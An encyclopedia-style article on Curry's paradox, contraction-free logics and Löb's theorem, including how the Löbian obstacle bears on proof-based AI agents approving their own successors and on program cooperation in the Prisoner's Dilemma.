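# Contraction-free logics and the limits on a reasoner's endorsement of its own reasoning

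## The Curry argument, and what it means to endorse one's own reasoning

Curry's paradox is an argument that appears to prove any statement, true or false, from the existence of a sentence such as "If this sentence is true, then all numbers are prime". The American logician Haskell Curry published the first modern version in 1942. A formal theory that can express claims about its own truths or proofs can usually form a sentence of this kind. In classical logic, such a theory then either proves everything or cannot prove that what it proves is true. Contraction-free logics are non-classical logics that restrict contraction, the step of using an assumption twice but counting it once. The Curry argument relies on this step, and without it some theories can prove claims about their own correctness that no consistent classical theory can prove.

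A reasoner here is a formal theory, consisting of a language, axioms and rules. It asserts what the theory proves. Self-endorsement means that a reasoner asserts, in its own language, that its reasoning is correct. Self-endorsement comes in several strengths, and how strong it can be depends on which rule of logic the reasoner omits.

### The informal argument

Let k be the sentence "If k is true, then P", where P may be any statement. Lionel Shapiro and Jc Beall, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017), set out the argument from k to P in six steps:

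1. Suppose that k is true.
2. Given what k states, it follows that if k is true, then P.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together give P.
4. So, with the supposition now dropped: if k is true, then P.
5. But that conditional is k itself. So k is true.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give P.

The six steps work for any P, so they can be used to prove that time is infinite or that all numbers are prime. A theory that contains a Curry sentence for every P and accepts each step is trivial, meaning that it proves every sentence of its language.

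There is thus a Curry sentence for each P, and Scha (2025), in *The paradoxicality of Curry*, observes that these sentences behave differently. When P is absurd, the sentence amounts to a denial of its own truth. When P is a logical truth such as "0 = 0", the conclusion is harmless, but something is still wrong with the argument for it. A proper proof that 0 = 0 depends on the meaning of "=", whereas the Curry argument would go through unchanged if "0 = 1" replaced "0 = 0".

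According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry on Curry’s Paradox*, Curry aimed the argument at two theories of functions, Alonzo Church's lambda calculus and his own combinatory logic, and the original version concerned properties and did not mention truth. The name seems to go back to a 1952 textbook by Frederic Fitch. In 1954 Moh Shaw-Kwei proposed to block the argument by giving up contraction, which Peter Geach and Arthur Prior cited with approval in 1955. Also in 1955, Geach and Martin Löb showed that a truth predicate is enough to construct the sentence. Löb credited the idea to the referee of a paper on provability. The referee, Leon Henkin, had noticed that the paper's main proof, of what logicians now call Löb's theorem, yields a paradox in ordinary English. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Notes to Curry’s Paradox* record that medieval logicians knew forerunners of the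 argument.

### Truth, provability and self-reference

Running the argument inside a formal theory requires a way to refer to sentences. Arithmetic provides one by assigning each sentence a number that serves as its name. A truth predicate T applies to these names, and T(A) is short for "the sentence named by A's number is true". A provability predicate Prov also applies to names, and Prov(A) means that the theory has a proof of A.

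The six steps use two principles about truth. Step 2 passes from T(A) to A, and step 5 passes from A to T(A). Many theories adopt the stronger principle of transparent truth, on which T(A) and A can replace each other everywhere, including inside longer sentences. For provability, the counterpart of step 5 is necessitation, the rule that the reasoner may assert Prov(A) once A has a proof. The counterpart of step 2 is the reflection schema, which consists of all sentences of the form Prov(A) → A.

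Logicians construct self-referential sentences by diagonalization. Panu Raatikainen proves the general result in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma*: for any property F that the language can express, there is a sentence D such that the theory proves D ↔ F(D). Leaving aside the coding, the construction starts with the phrase "filling the gap in x with the name of x gives a sentence with property F", where x marks the phrase's own gap. Filling that gap with the phrase's own name gives the sentence D. D attributes F to the sentence obtained by filling the phrase's gap with the phrase's name, and that sentence is D itself. Arbital's *Diagonal lemma* compares this to a quine, a program that prints its own source code.

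One choice for F is "if x is true, then P". Diagonalization then gives a sentence K for which the theory proves K ↔ (T(K) → P). If truth is transparent, T(K) can be replaced by K, so K is interchangeable with K → P. A sentence with this property is called a Curry sentence for P.

Banning deliberate self-reference would not remove Curry sentences from ordinary speech. In *Disarming a Paradox of Validity*, the philosopher Hartry Field imagines someone in a room with two blackboards who writes on one of them, "If the last sentence on the east wall's blackboard is true, then B." The writer means the other board. If the board with this sentence is actually the one on the east wall, the writer has produced a Curry sentence by mistake.

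A similar argument applies to provability. Let G be a sentence for which the theory proves G ↔ (Prov(G) → P), and suppose Prov(G). By reflection, G holds, so Prov(G) → P holds, and therefore P. Discharging the supposition gives Prov(G) → P, which is equivalent to G. The theory has now proved G, so by necessitation it proves Prov(G), and P follows. The argument needs only reflection and necessitation, not full interchange of A with Prov(A), which would be absurd for provability. A classical theory with necessitation therefore becomes trivial if it adds the reflection schema for its own proofs.

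### The rules of logic at work

Six rules or laws matter in what follows. In the table, "follows from" is the relation that logicians write as ⊢.

| Rule or law | What it permits | Everyday instance |
|---|---|---|
| Detachment (modus ponens) | From A and A → B, infer B | It is Monday. If it is Monday, the museum is shut. So the museum is shut. |
| Conditional proof | If B follows from A, assert A → B | Supposing the train is late, a traveller works out that she will miss the ferry. She may then state outright: "If the train is late, I will miss the ferry." |
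| Cut | If A follows from X, and B follows from A together with Y, then B follows from X and Y | The timetable gives the arrival time, and the arrival time plus the length of the walk gives the time at the hotel. So the timetable and the walk give the time at the hotel. |
| Structural contraction | If B follows from A used twice, B follows from A used once | A detective uses "It was Monday" to show that the museum was shut and again to show that the market was open, but lists it as one piece of evidence. |
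| Contraction law | From A → (A → B), get A → B | "If it rains, then if it rains the match is off" comes to "If it rains, the match is off." |
| Pseudo modus ponens | Assert (A ∧ (A → B)) → B | "If it is Monday, and the museum is shut if it is Monday, then the museum is shut." |

Detachment and pseudo modus ponens look alike, but detachment is something a reasoner does with two assertions it has already made, while pseudo modus ponens is a further sentence that the reasoner asserts. Beall and Murzi (2011), in *Two flavors of Curry's paradox*, insist on also distinguishing the two forms of contraction. Structural contraction applies to assumptions of every form and is stated without "if", whereas the contraction law is about the conditional.

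Structural contraction seems beyond question for facts, since using a fact does not use it up, but it is plainly wrong for resources, since two coins may buy a coffee when one does not. Jean-Yves Girard's linear logic of 1987 counts every use of a premise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Substructural Logics* presents it as a model of processes and resource use. Such a logic has two kinds of "and". Ordinary conjunction, A ∧ B, does not count uses, so A is equivalent to A ∧ A. With fusion, A ∘ B, which does count them, C follows from A ∘ B exactly when C follows from A and B each used once, and A need not entail A ∘ A.

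A reasoner who never adopted the contraction law may have it anyway, because detachment and conditional proof together produce it:

1. A → (A → B) (given)
2. A (supposition)
3. A → B (from 1 and 2, by detachment)
4. B (from 2 and 3, by detachment)
5. A → B (from 2 to 4, by conditional proof)

The supposition on line 2 is used at lines 3 and 4, and line 5 discharges both uses at once. This is structural contraction, which textbook proof systems build in without comment. In a logic that counts uses, line 4 shows that B follows from two uses of A. Each application of conditional proof then discharges one use, so after two applications the reasoner has A → (A → B), the sentence on line 1.

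### Two derivations of P

Let K be a Curry sentence for P, so that K and K → P can replace each other. By the contraction law, P follows in five lines:

1. K → K (everything implies itself)
2. K → (K → P) (from 1, replacing the second K)
3. K → P (from 2, by the contraction law)
4. K (from 3, replacing K → P)
5. P (from 3 and 4, by detachment)

The argument does not need line 1. Bimbó (2006), in *Curry-Type Paradoxes*, reconstructs a version that starts from a sentence M interchangeable with M → (M → P). The contraction law, written as a single conditional, has the instance (M → (M → P)) → (M → P). Replacing its antecedent with M gives M → (M → P). This is interchangeable with M, so M follows as well, and two uses of detachment then give P. Giving up the principle that everything implies itself would therefore not be enough to block the argument.

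Robert Meyer, Richard Routley and Michael Dunn found in 1979 that P also follows without any appeal to the contraction law:

1. (K ∧ (K → P)) → P (pseudo modus ponens)
2. (K ∧ K) → P (from 1, replacing K → P by K)
3. K → P (from 2, since K ∧ K is equivalent to K)
4. K (from 3, replacing K → P)
5. P (from 3 and 4, by detachment)

This second derivation shows that removing the contraction law from the axioms still leaves the theory trivial if it keeps pseudo modus ponens, which may look like a harmless record of how "if" works. The version stated with fusion, (K ∘ (K → P)) → P, avoids this problem and is acceptable in a logic without contraction. It leads to (K ∘ K) → P, but the derivation stops there because K used once does not supply K ∘ K.

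Both derivations swap sentences inside a longer conditional, so both need transparent truth. Field points out that a theory whose only rules for truth go from T(A) to A and from A to T(A) can keep pseudo modus ponens, the contraction law and every other valid sentence of classical logic. It must still give up conditional proof, because the six-step argument uses only those two rules for truth.

### Why tolerating contradictions does not help

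The best-known paradox of truth is the Liar, a sentence equivalent to its own negation. In classical logic it leads to a contradiction, from which everything follows. Paraconsistent logics let a theory prove both A and not-A without proving everything, so they can contain the Liar. They don't thereby block either derivation above, because neither uses "not" and both reach P without going through a contradiction. Geach wrote in 1955 that anyone who wants to keep the naive view of truth must change the elementary rules for "if". Meyer, Routley and Dunn identified paraconsistent logics in which Curry's argument still makes the naive theory of truth prove everything. One is the relevant logic R, which tolerates contradictions but whose conditional obeys the contraction law.

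Prior made the connection tighter by arguing that the Liar uses only those properties of negation that the conditional shares. Shapiro and Beall generalize this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They consider any operation ⊙ on sentences for which A and ⊙A together prove P, and for which ⊙A is provable whenever it follows from A. If some sentence C is interchangeable with ⊙C, the theory proves P. In classical logic, negation meets both conditions, and so does the operation that turns A into A → P.

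Logics that leave some sentences without a truth value can also fail. In Jan Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic the conditional does not obey the contraction law, so the usual Curry argument is invalid. But Moh observed that one can define a new conditional, A ⇒ B, as A → (A → B). This conditional does contract, so we can again prove P from a sentence K that is interchangeable with K ⇒ P. If a theory has transparent truth, its language must therefore not be able to define any connective that contracts in the theory. Beall and Murzi, following Greg Restall, call such theories robustly contraction-free. They count a connective ⇒ as contracting if A → B yields A ⇒ B, if A and A ⇒ B yield B, and if A ⇒ (A ⇒ B) yields A ⇒ B.

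### Strengths of self-endorsement

A reasoner can vouch for itself in at least six ways:

1. It asserts T(A) for each sentence A that it asserts.
2. Its truth predicate is transparent.
3. It asserts the reflection schema, Prov(A) → A, for every sentence A.
4. It asserts its own consistency, that is, that it has no proof of an absurdity such as 0 = 1.
5. It asserts of each of its rules, one at a time, that the rule preserves truth.
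6. It asserts in a single generalization that all its rules preserve truth.

These do not form a single order from weakest to strongest. A reasoner that asserts T(A) after asserting A takes on little further commitment, and it gains no assurance about anything it has yet to prove. Transparent truth is much stronger, since it lets the reasoner add or remove T under suppositions and inside conditionals, and it yields T(A) → A for every A. Yet a reasoner could accept all of that without taking a position on whether its own proofs lead to truths, because T(A) → A is not about proof.

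The reflection schema does mention provability, and it comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by trusting a method of reasoning. Arguably, anyone who accepts a theory is also committed to its reflection schema. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) proposes principles for what a person is committed to by accepting a mathematical theory. Under those principles, the commitments include at least every instance of uniform reflection, a stronger form of the schema which says that, for every number n, if the theory proves that n has a given property, then n has it. A classical reasoner can meet this commitment only by moving to a stronger theory, which cannot prove its own reflection schema either.

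One instance of the reflection schema, Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, amounts to a statement of consistency, because 0 is not 1 and the instance therefore implies that there is no proof of 0 = 1. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent classical theory with a modest amount of arithmetic and a standard provability predicate cannot prove its own consistency. Field concludes that such a theory cannot have the whole schema either.

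The Curry argument also restricts what a theory can assert about its own rules. The truth-preservation principle, which sounds like a definition of validity, states that if the premises of a valid argument are true, its conclusion is true. Beall and Murzi show that asserting this principle for detachment commits a theory with transparent truth to pseudo modus ponens. Detachment takes the premise A ∧ (A → B) to the conclusion B, so the principle gives T(A ∧ (A → B)) → T(B). Transparency removes both occurrences of T, leaving (A ∧ (A → B)) → B, from which Meyer, Routley and Dunn's derivation proves every sentence. A theory that keeps structural contraction and detachment can therefore use detachment throughout, but it cannot assert that detachment preserves truth without becoming trivial.

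Beall and Field both accept this result but deny that it is a defect, because if transparent truth is only a device for restating sentences, it was never meant to explain validity. That reply has some force, though it leaves the reasoner relying on a rule it cannot endorse in the most natural words. Murzi and Shapiro (2015), in *Validity and truth-preservation*, dispute the result itself. They show that the standard arguments for it fail once one restricts structural contraction and takes care over how premises combine. With fusion in place of ordinary conjunction, the claim about detachment becomes (A ∘ (A → B)) → B, which is harmless.

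The last item on the list differs from the one before it as "all" differs from "each", and the difference can matter a great deal. If a theory proves that all its axioms are true and that all its rules preserve truth, it can prove by induction on the length of proofs that all its theorems are true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, the theory thereby proves its own consistency. Gödel's theorem rules this out for a consistent classical theory, so the reasoning has to fail somewhere, and Field (2006), in *Truth and the Unprovability of Consistency*, finds that where it fails depends on the theory of truth. Some theories of truth prove that certain of their own axioms are false or that certain of their rules do not preserve truth. *A Note on the Unprovability of Consistency in Formal Theories of Truth* describes a milder case, in which a theory proves no such thing about its axioms or rules but still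 cannot prove that all its axioms are true. The paper attributes this to the theory's having infinitely many axioms that no finite list can replace.

### Four places to block the argument

One can restrict the principle about truth or provability, at step 2 or step 5 of the informal argument, and keep all of classical logic. Alfred Tarski's hierarchy of languages does this by letting each language express truth only for the languages below it. Ordinary arithmetic also does this, since it has necessitation for its own proofs but lacks the reflection schema.

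Restricting contraction blocks step 3. The argument uses the supposition that k is true twice, once to reach "if k is true, then P" and again to detach P. P therefore follows only from two uses of the supposition, and conditional proof cannot turn that into the conditional at step 4. This response keeps detachment and conditional proof, but in forms that track how many times a supposition is used. Field thinks the response is needlessly radical. He grants that one could probably build a weak arithmetic without structural contraction and add a schema postulating its own soundness, which would avoid the limit set by Gödel's second theorem, but he doubts that many people would find this worthwhile.

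Field prefers to restrict conditional proof. On this view P does follow from the supposition, and the error is in step 4, which turns that into the assertion "if k is true, then P". Some defenders explain this with models that contain impossible worlds as well as possible ones. Whether B follows from A depends only on the possible worlds, but the truth of A → B depends on the impossible ones too, so the conditional can fail even though the inference is good. Restricting conditional proof this way means giving up pseudo modus ponens, and with it the claim that detachment preserves truth. Beall and Murzi also object that a parallel paradox arises for a predicate meaning "B follows from A", where a counterpart of conditional proof is harder to reject.

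The remaining option is to accept both "if k is true, then P" and "k is true" but refuse the last step. Beall, in a 2015 work, gives up detachment. David Ripley gives up cut, so what follows from a proved result need not be provable. He defends this by reading "B follows from A" as a constraint on attitudes, on which it is incoherent to accept A while rejecting B. It may then be incoherent to reject k, and incoherent to accept k while rejecting P, yet coherent to reject P without accepting k.

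These responses are less distinct than their labels suggest. A logician who restricts contraction holds that detachment is valid when its premises combine by fusion (∘). Another might keep contraction and hold that detachment is valid from A ∘ (A → B) but not from A ∧ (A → B). Field suspects that the disagreement between them may be largely verbal.

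## Peano arithmetic and agents that act on proofs

Peano arithmetic is the standard axiomatic theory of the natural numbers. It uses classical logic, including contraction, so it cannot prove every instance of the reflection schema. Löb showed in 1955 that it proves Prov(A) → A only for sentences A that it also proves. The same holds for stronger theories with a standard provability predicate, such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. Since 2013, AI safety researchers have studied what this limit means for a program that acts only on what it can prove and that may build its own successor.

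### Löb's theorem

The proof uses three facts about Prov, which logicians call the derivability conditions. Graham Priest, in an essay for Inference (2021), notes that Gödel already saw that they hold for any sufficiently strong theory of arithmetic:

1. If the theory proves A, then it proves Prov(A).
2. The theory proves Prov(A → B) → (Prov(A) → Prov(B)).
3. The theory proves Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)).

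Condition 1, necessitation, holds because checking a proof is a finite calculation, and arithmetic can reproduce any finite calculation. Under condition 2, if a conditional and its antecedent both have proofs, so does the consequent. Condition 3 resembles condition 1, but it is a sentence of the theory, and the theory proves it even when A has no proof.

Löb's theorem states that if the theory proves Prov(A) → A, then it proves A. To prove it, take a sentence G for which the theory proves G ↔ (Prov(G) → A). Diagonalization supplies one. The theory then proves each of the following lines:

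1. Prov(A) → A (the assumption of the theorem)
2. G → (Prov(G) → A) (from the choice of G)
3. Prov(G → (Prov(G) → A)) (from 2, by condition 1)
4. Prov(G) → Prov(Prov(G) → A) (from 3, by condition 2)
5. Prov(G) → (Prov(Prov(G)) → Prov(A)) (from 4, by condition 2)
6. Prov(Prov(G)) → (Prov(G) → Prov(A)) (from 5, exchanging the two antecedents)
7. Prov(G) → (Prov(G) → Prov(A)) (from 6, by condition 3)
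8. **Prov(G) → Prov(A) (from 7, by the contraction law)**
9. Prov(G) → A (from 8 and 1)
10. G (from 9 and the choice of G)
11. Prov(G) (from 10, by condition 1)
12. A (from 9 and 11, by detachment)

Only line 8 uses contraction. It uses Prov(G) twice to reach Prov(A), once to obtain Prov(Prov(G) → A) and once to obtain Prov(Prov(G)). In a contraction-free logic, the derivation would stop at line 7.

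Löb proved his theorem to answer a question from Henkin. Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability, has no proof if the theory is consistent. Henkin asked whether a sentence H that is equivalent to Prov(H) has a proof. Half of that equivalence is Prov(H) → H, so by Löb's theorem the theory proves H.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem. Anyone who proved in Peano arithmetic the seemingly safe claim that the hypothesis is true if it is provable would also have a proof of the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

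### The same argument for truth and for provability

Priest sets Löb's proof beside the Curry argument. In the right-hand column below, K is a sentence equivalent to T(K) → A.

| Stage | Provability | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reference | G ↔ (Prov(G) → A) | K ↔ (T(K) → A) |
| Before contraction | Prov(G) → (Prov(G) → Prov(A)) | T(K) → (T(K) → A) |
| After contraction | Prov(G) → Prov(A) | T(K) → A |
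| Extra assumption | Prov(A) → A, which gives Prov(G) → A | none |
| The sentence itself | G, then Prov(G) | K, then T(K) |
| Conclusion | A | A |

For truth, the line before contraction takes one step, because T(K) yields K. For provability, reaching the corresponding line takes all three derivability conditions, and the line has Prov(A) where the Curry argument has A. The assumption Prov(A) → A lets the argument get from Prov(A) to A. The reasoning that produces a paradox about truth therefore produces a theorem about provability, which applies only to those A that meet the assumption.

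Löb's theorem also strengthens the previous section's argument against reflection. That argument applied reflection to the self-referential sentence G, but Löb's proof applies it only to A, which may be an ordinary statement about numbers. So excluding self-referential sentences from reflection does not solve the problem. If a theory adds Prov(A) → A as an axiom, where Prov covers proofs that use the new axiom, the theory proves A.

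The usual diagnosis is that both arguments are valid but rest on a false assumption. The Curry argument assumes that T(A) ↔ A holds for every A, and the other assumes that a theory can prove every instance of reflection, Prov(A) → A. Priest finds the comparison strained. Those who restrict the principle about truth think that some of its instances are not true. But if the axioms of arithmetic are true, every instance of reflection is true as well, and the theory merely fails to prove some of them. An axiom system is supposed to capture the truths of its subject, so one might well want a system that proves them all. Priest concludes that such a system would have to give up either contraction or detachment.

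### Consistency and the tower of theories

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is 0 = 1. Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to the statement that the theory is consistent, so a theory that proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1. In this case G is equivalent to "G has no proof", which makes it Gödel's sentence.

A classical theory can still prove reflection for each sentence A that it has proved, because a conditional follows from its consequent. This gives no assurance, since the theory has already proved A. It can also prove reflection for weaker theories, which does give assurance. For example, ZFC can define truth for the language of arithmetic, and it proves that everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true. Peano arithmetic proves reflection for any finite selection of its own axioms, but it does not prove the generalization that every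 finite selection is consistent. Any proof uses only finitely many axioms, so that generalization would amount to the consistency of Peano arithmetic.

These facts suggest building a tower of theories. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, start with T₀, which is ZFC. T₁ adds to T₀ the uniform reflection schema for T₀, which covers all numbers at once. T₂ adds to T₁ the same schema for T₁, and so on. If ZFC is consistent with the existence of an inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large set, then all of these theories are consistent. Each theory proves reflection for those below it, but not for itself or those above.

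Each step up the tower adds new theorems as well as assurance. In the hydra game of Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris (1982), for example, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new ones according to a fixed rule. For each particular height, Peano arithmetic proves that the player always wins against hydras of that height, but it does not prove the general statement that the player wins at every height. Adding uniform reflection for Peano arithmetic makes the general statement provable, because Peano arithmetic proves that each of the separate statements has a proof. A reasoner that moves down the tower gives up theorems of this kind.

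### An agent that must approve its successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied these results to a program that acts on proofs. The agent has a goal and a theory T, and it takes an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action achieves the goal. (In the full version it may also take actions with no important effect.) One available action is to build another agent, perhaps a faster or better-designed version of itself, that follows the same rule with the same T. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say that agents "tile" if each can approve a successor like itself, so that the pattern repeats from one generation to the next.

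Write Good(b) for "action b achieves the goal". Before building the successor, the parent has to prove in T that whatever the successor does will be good. The natural argument has three lines:

1. If the successor takes action b, then T proves Good(b). (from the successor's source code)
2. If T proves Good(b), then Good(b). (reflection for T)
3. So if the successor takes action b, then Good(b).

The parent can establish line 1 by inspecting the successor's program. Approval fails at line 2, because by Löb's theorem the parent can prove line 2 only for actions it can already prove good. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It concerns only proofs that the parent has not seen, since the parent can check any particular proof of Good(b) it is given and adopt the conclusion.

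The parent would not need line 2 if it could predict each of its successor's actions and check them itself. But a successor that predictable would hardly be an improvement on the parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required the parent to approve a successor through general reasoning about its design rather than by predicting its choices. They called this requirement the Vingean principle.

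If the parent uses T₁ and the successor uses T₀, line 2 is an instance of the parent's axioms and the argument goes through, but the successor has the weaker theory. As Fallenstein and Soares observe, an agent that starts with T₇ can rewrite itself seven times before it reaches T₀ and can approve no further rewrite by this argument. One can extend the tower past all the finite levels with a theory that includes every Tₙ, but an agent that uses this theory must still give its successor one from a lower level. The levels are numbered by ordinals, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so an agent that starts at a higher level still reaches a point where it can approve no more rewrites this way.

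Fallenstein and Soares work out a version for agents that compare expected utilities. One component, the suggester, proposes an action together with a proof in the theory T that its expected utility is at least that of a default action. The designers don't need to trust the suggester, because a second component, the verifier, checks the proof and carries out the default action if the proof is faulty. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can see that this agent does at least as well as the default. The agent cannot repeat that reasoning about its own next decision, since it would need reflection for T. If the designers add the missing reflection schema as an axiom that also covers proofs using the axiom, then by Löb's theorem the agent proves that every action, however bad, is at least as good as the default.

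The same authors find a further problem for Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program designed to rewrite itself once it proves that the rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. The machine cannot prove its own theory consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine could prove anything, and it might happen to accept the best possible plan because of a worthless proof. Because the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

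### Attempts to repair the agent

Replacing "good" with a looser standard, "acceptable", does not repair the problem, because an agent that used it would approve every action, including disastrous ones. Under this standard, an action is acceptable if it is good or if T proves that it is acceptable. Diagonalization supplies a predicate Ok with this property. Prov(Ok(b)) → Ok(b) then holds by definition, as it did for Henkin's sentence, so by Löb's theorem T proves Ok(b) for every action b.

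Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid both the obstacle and inconsistency. The first is a sequence of theories S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, in which each theory proves reflection for the next. A simple version fails because raising every index by one turns a proof in S₀ into a proof in S₁, so S₀ could prove that S₁ proves everything S₀ does. Together with reflection for S₁, this would give S₀ reflection for itself. In the repaired version, an axiom gives Sₙ reflection for Sₙ₊₁ on the condition that n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in set theory. For any particular n, a calculation confirms the condition and makes reflection available. None of the theories can prove that the condition holds for every n, because that would prove set theory consistent, so none can raise all the indices at once.

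An agent with one of these theories can approve successors without end, and no generation falls below a fixed minimum of strength. But S₀ proves that it would be inconsistent if the condition held for every n, and so it proves that the condition fails for some n. It therefore proves that set theory is inconsistent, while also proving, of each particular number, that the number does not code a contradiction in set theory. Logicians call a theory omega-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a property and also proves, of each particular number, that the number lacks it. Such a theory may be consistent, but some of what it proves is false of the ordinary natural numbers.

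The second construction, parametric polymorphism, adds to the theory a constant k whose value the agent does not know. Under the new axiom, if k is greater than 0 and the theory proves A, then A holds with k replaced by k − 1. When k is 0, the axiom is vacuously true. If all the axioms are true when k is n, then so is everything the theory proves, which makes the new axiom true when k is n + 1. By induction, the axioms are true for any value of k. When a successor proves that its actions are safe for k steps, the parent concludes that they are safe for k − 1 steps. An outside observer can take k to be as large as they like, but it is hard to say what k would mean to the agent.

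Benja Fallenstein later constructed an infinite sequence of theories that prove only truths. Each theory proves a form of reflection for the next, restricted to statements of the form "for all n, n has property F", where a computer can check whether a given number has F. Many safety requirements have this form. Fallenstein and Soares give the example "for every time t, the AI does not destroy the world before t". They also show how to put comparisons of total expected reward into this form, provided that later rewards count for less and a computer can calculate the quantities involved. Agents that use this sequence can keep approving rewrites indefinitely. A companion report, *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014), simplifies the conditions for such approval in environments that can be described by a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. A different kind of repair gives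 the agent a paraconsistent logic.

### The procrastination paradox

A repair can also allow too much trust. Yudkowsky showed this in 2013 with an example that Fallenstein and Soares retell. An agent wants a button pressed at some time and does not care when. At each step it can press the button, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Since it trusts that proof, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way and that it need not press it now. It reasons the same way at every later step, so the button never gets pressed.

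The argument also works with consistent theories, such as the theories Sₙ in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's first construction. Suppose that agent n uses Sₙ and holds back whenever Sₙ proves that some later agent will press the button. Agent n can prove that agent n + 1 either presses the button or has a proof in Sₙ₊₁ that a later agent will. By reflection for Sₙ₊₁, agent n concludes that some later agent will press it. Every agent therefore holds back, so the statement each one proved is false. That statement, "there is a later time at which an agent presses the button", is existential, and Fallenstein's restricted reflection excludes statements of this kind.

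Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle has a benefit. An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot trust the next agent's proof, so it presses the button itself. The paradox also extends beyond formal proof. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a logic that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those probabilities, partly to get around the obstacle. Fallenstein found nearly the same failure in that logic.

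The example's importance is open to dispute. It needs an endless series of agents and a goal with no deadline. If there were a last agent, or if the reward shrank over time, someone would have a reason to act. Some readers have concluded that such infinite problems are too remote to matter. But a person sees at once that the button won't get pressed unless someone presses it at some point, and a theory of trust that fails in so plain a case may also be unreliable where the error is harder to see.

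### Relying on a logic without proving it sound

Critics have also questioned whether the obstacle is real. People routinely rely on their own reasoning without a proof that it is sound, and no reasoner could get started otherwise. Whether the theorems of a logic L are true depends on what its symbols refer to, and the critics argue that this question falls outside L. In their view, an agent's belief that L is sound is an assumption, held outside L, about how L's formal results apply to the world. This assumption covers proofs in L from any source, so the agent can accept a successor's proofs for the same reason it accepts its own.

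The usual reply depends on whether this belief influences which actions the agent approves. If it does not, the agent is the one Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described, and it will still refuse to build the successor. If it does, the agent in effect reasons with a stronger system L′, which consists of L and the assumption that L is sound. This assumption is harmless and lets the agent approve successors that rely on L, but not successors that rely on L′, as the agent itself does. Adding the assumption that L′ is sound produces a third system with the same limitation, and a single assumption that also asserts its own soundness makes Löb's theorem an obstacle again.

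The critics can answer that the successor does not need L′, because both agents might hold the extra belief but act only on proofs in L. This allows a useful kind of delegation, in which a parent acts on any valid proof in L that a more powerful helper finds. But the helper then has less freedom than the parent, whose decision to trust it rested on L′. Löb's theorem stops an agent from using the standards it acts on to justify a successor that acts on all the same standards, though the critics are right that it does not stop anyone from relying on a logic.

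### Löb's theorem as a means of cooperation

A real program can search only for proofs up to some length, but a bounded form of Löb's theorem still limits what it can prove about its own proofs. For a fixed length and a fixed sentence A, a theory can prove "if A has a proof of at most that length, then A" by examining every proof that short, though the list soon becomes unmanageable as the length grows. Critch shows that a general proof, covering every number k, is not available for arbitrary statements p(k). If the theory proves, for all k at once, that p(k) holds whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) characters, and f grows fast enough, then the theory also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

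Critch applies the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the version Critch considers, which Moshe Tennenholtz first studied in 2004, the players are programs that can read each other's source code. Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so it defects if the other program's code has even an added comment.

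Critch's program FairBot searches all proofs of up to k characters for one showing that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other when k is sufficiently large, even though each search seems to depend on the other succeeding first, which suggests that both will fail and both copies will defect. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first. To prove the result, let p(k) be the statement that FairBot cooperates with itself when its limit is k. FairBot's code guarantees that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true, and the theory can prove this from the code. Bounded Löb then gives p(k) for all sufficiently large k.

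In the successor case, reflection was a general claim that T is reliable, which the parent could not prove. Here the programmer wrote FairBot so that the required instance of reflection is true, and Löb's theorem turns that instance into a proof of cooperation. The result also holds for two different programs if each cooperates when it finds a suitable proof that the other will. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses the bounded theorem in the same way to show that DupocBot, a program that searches for proofs, cooperates with its own copy whenever its limit is large enough. The 2026 paper uses an extension of Peano arithmetic, for which it does not need Critch's assumptions about the efficiency of the proof system.

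### Trust without proof

Some recent work does not require an agent to prove that its successor's actions are good. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to reasoning with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this with agents that maximize expected utility. It defines an agent as trusting a later version of itself if the agent does not prefer to modify that version when given the chance.

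Their agents follow updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. In one version, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. If results depend only on outward behaviour, the agent gains nothing by modifying itself, because some plan without self-modification produces the same behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this proof unsatisfying because an agent that makes all its decisions in a single calculation never has to trust a later decision.

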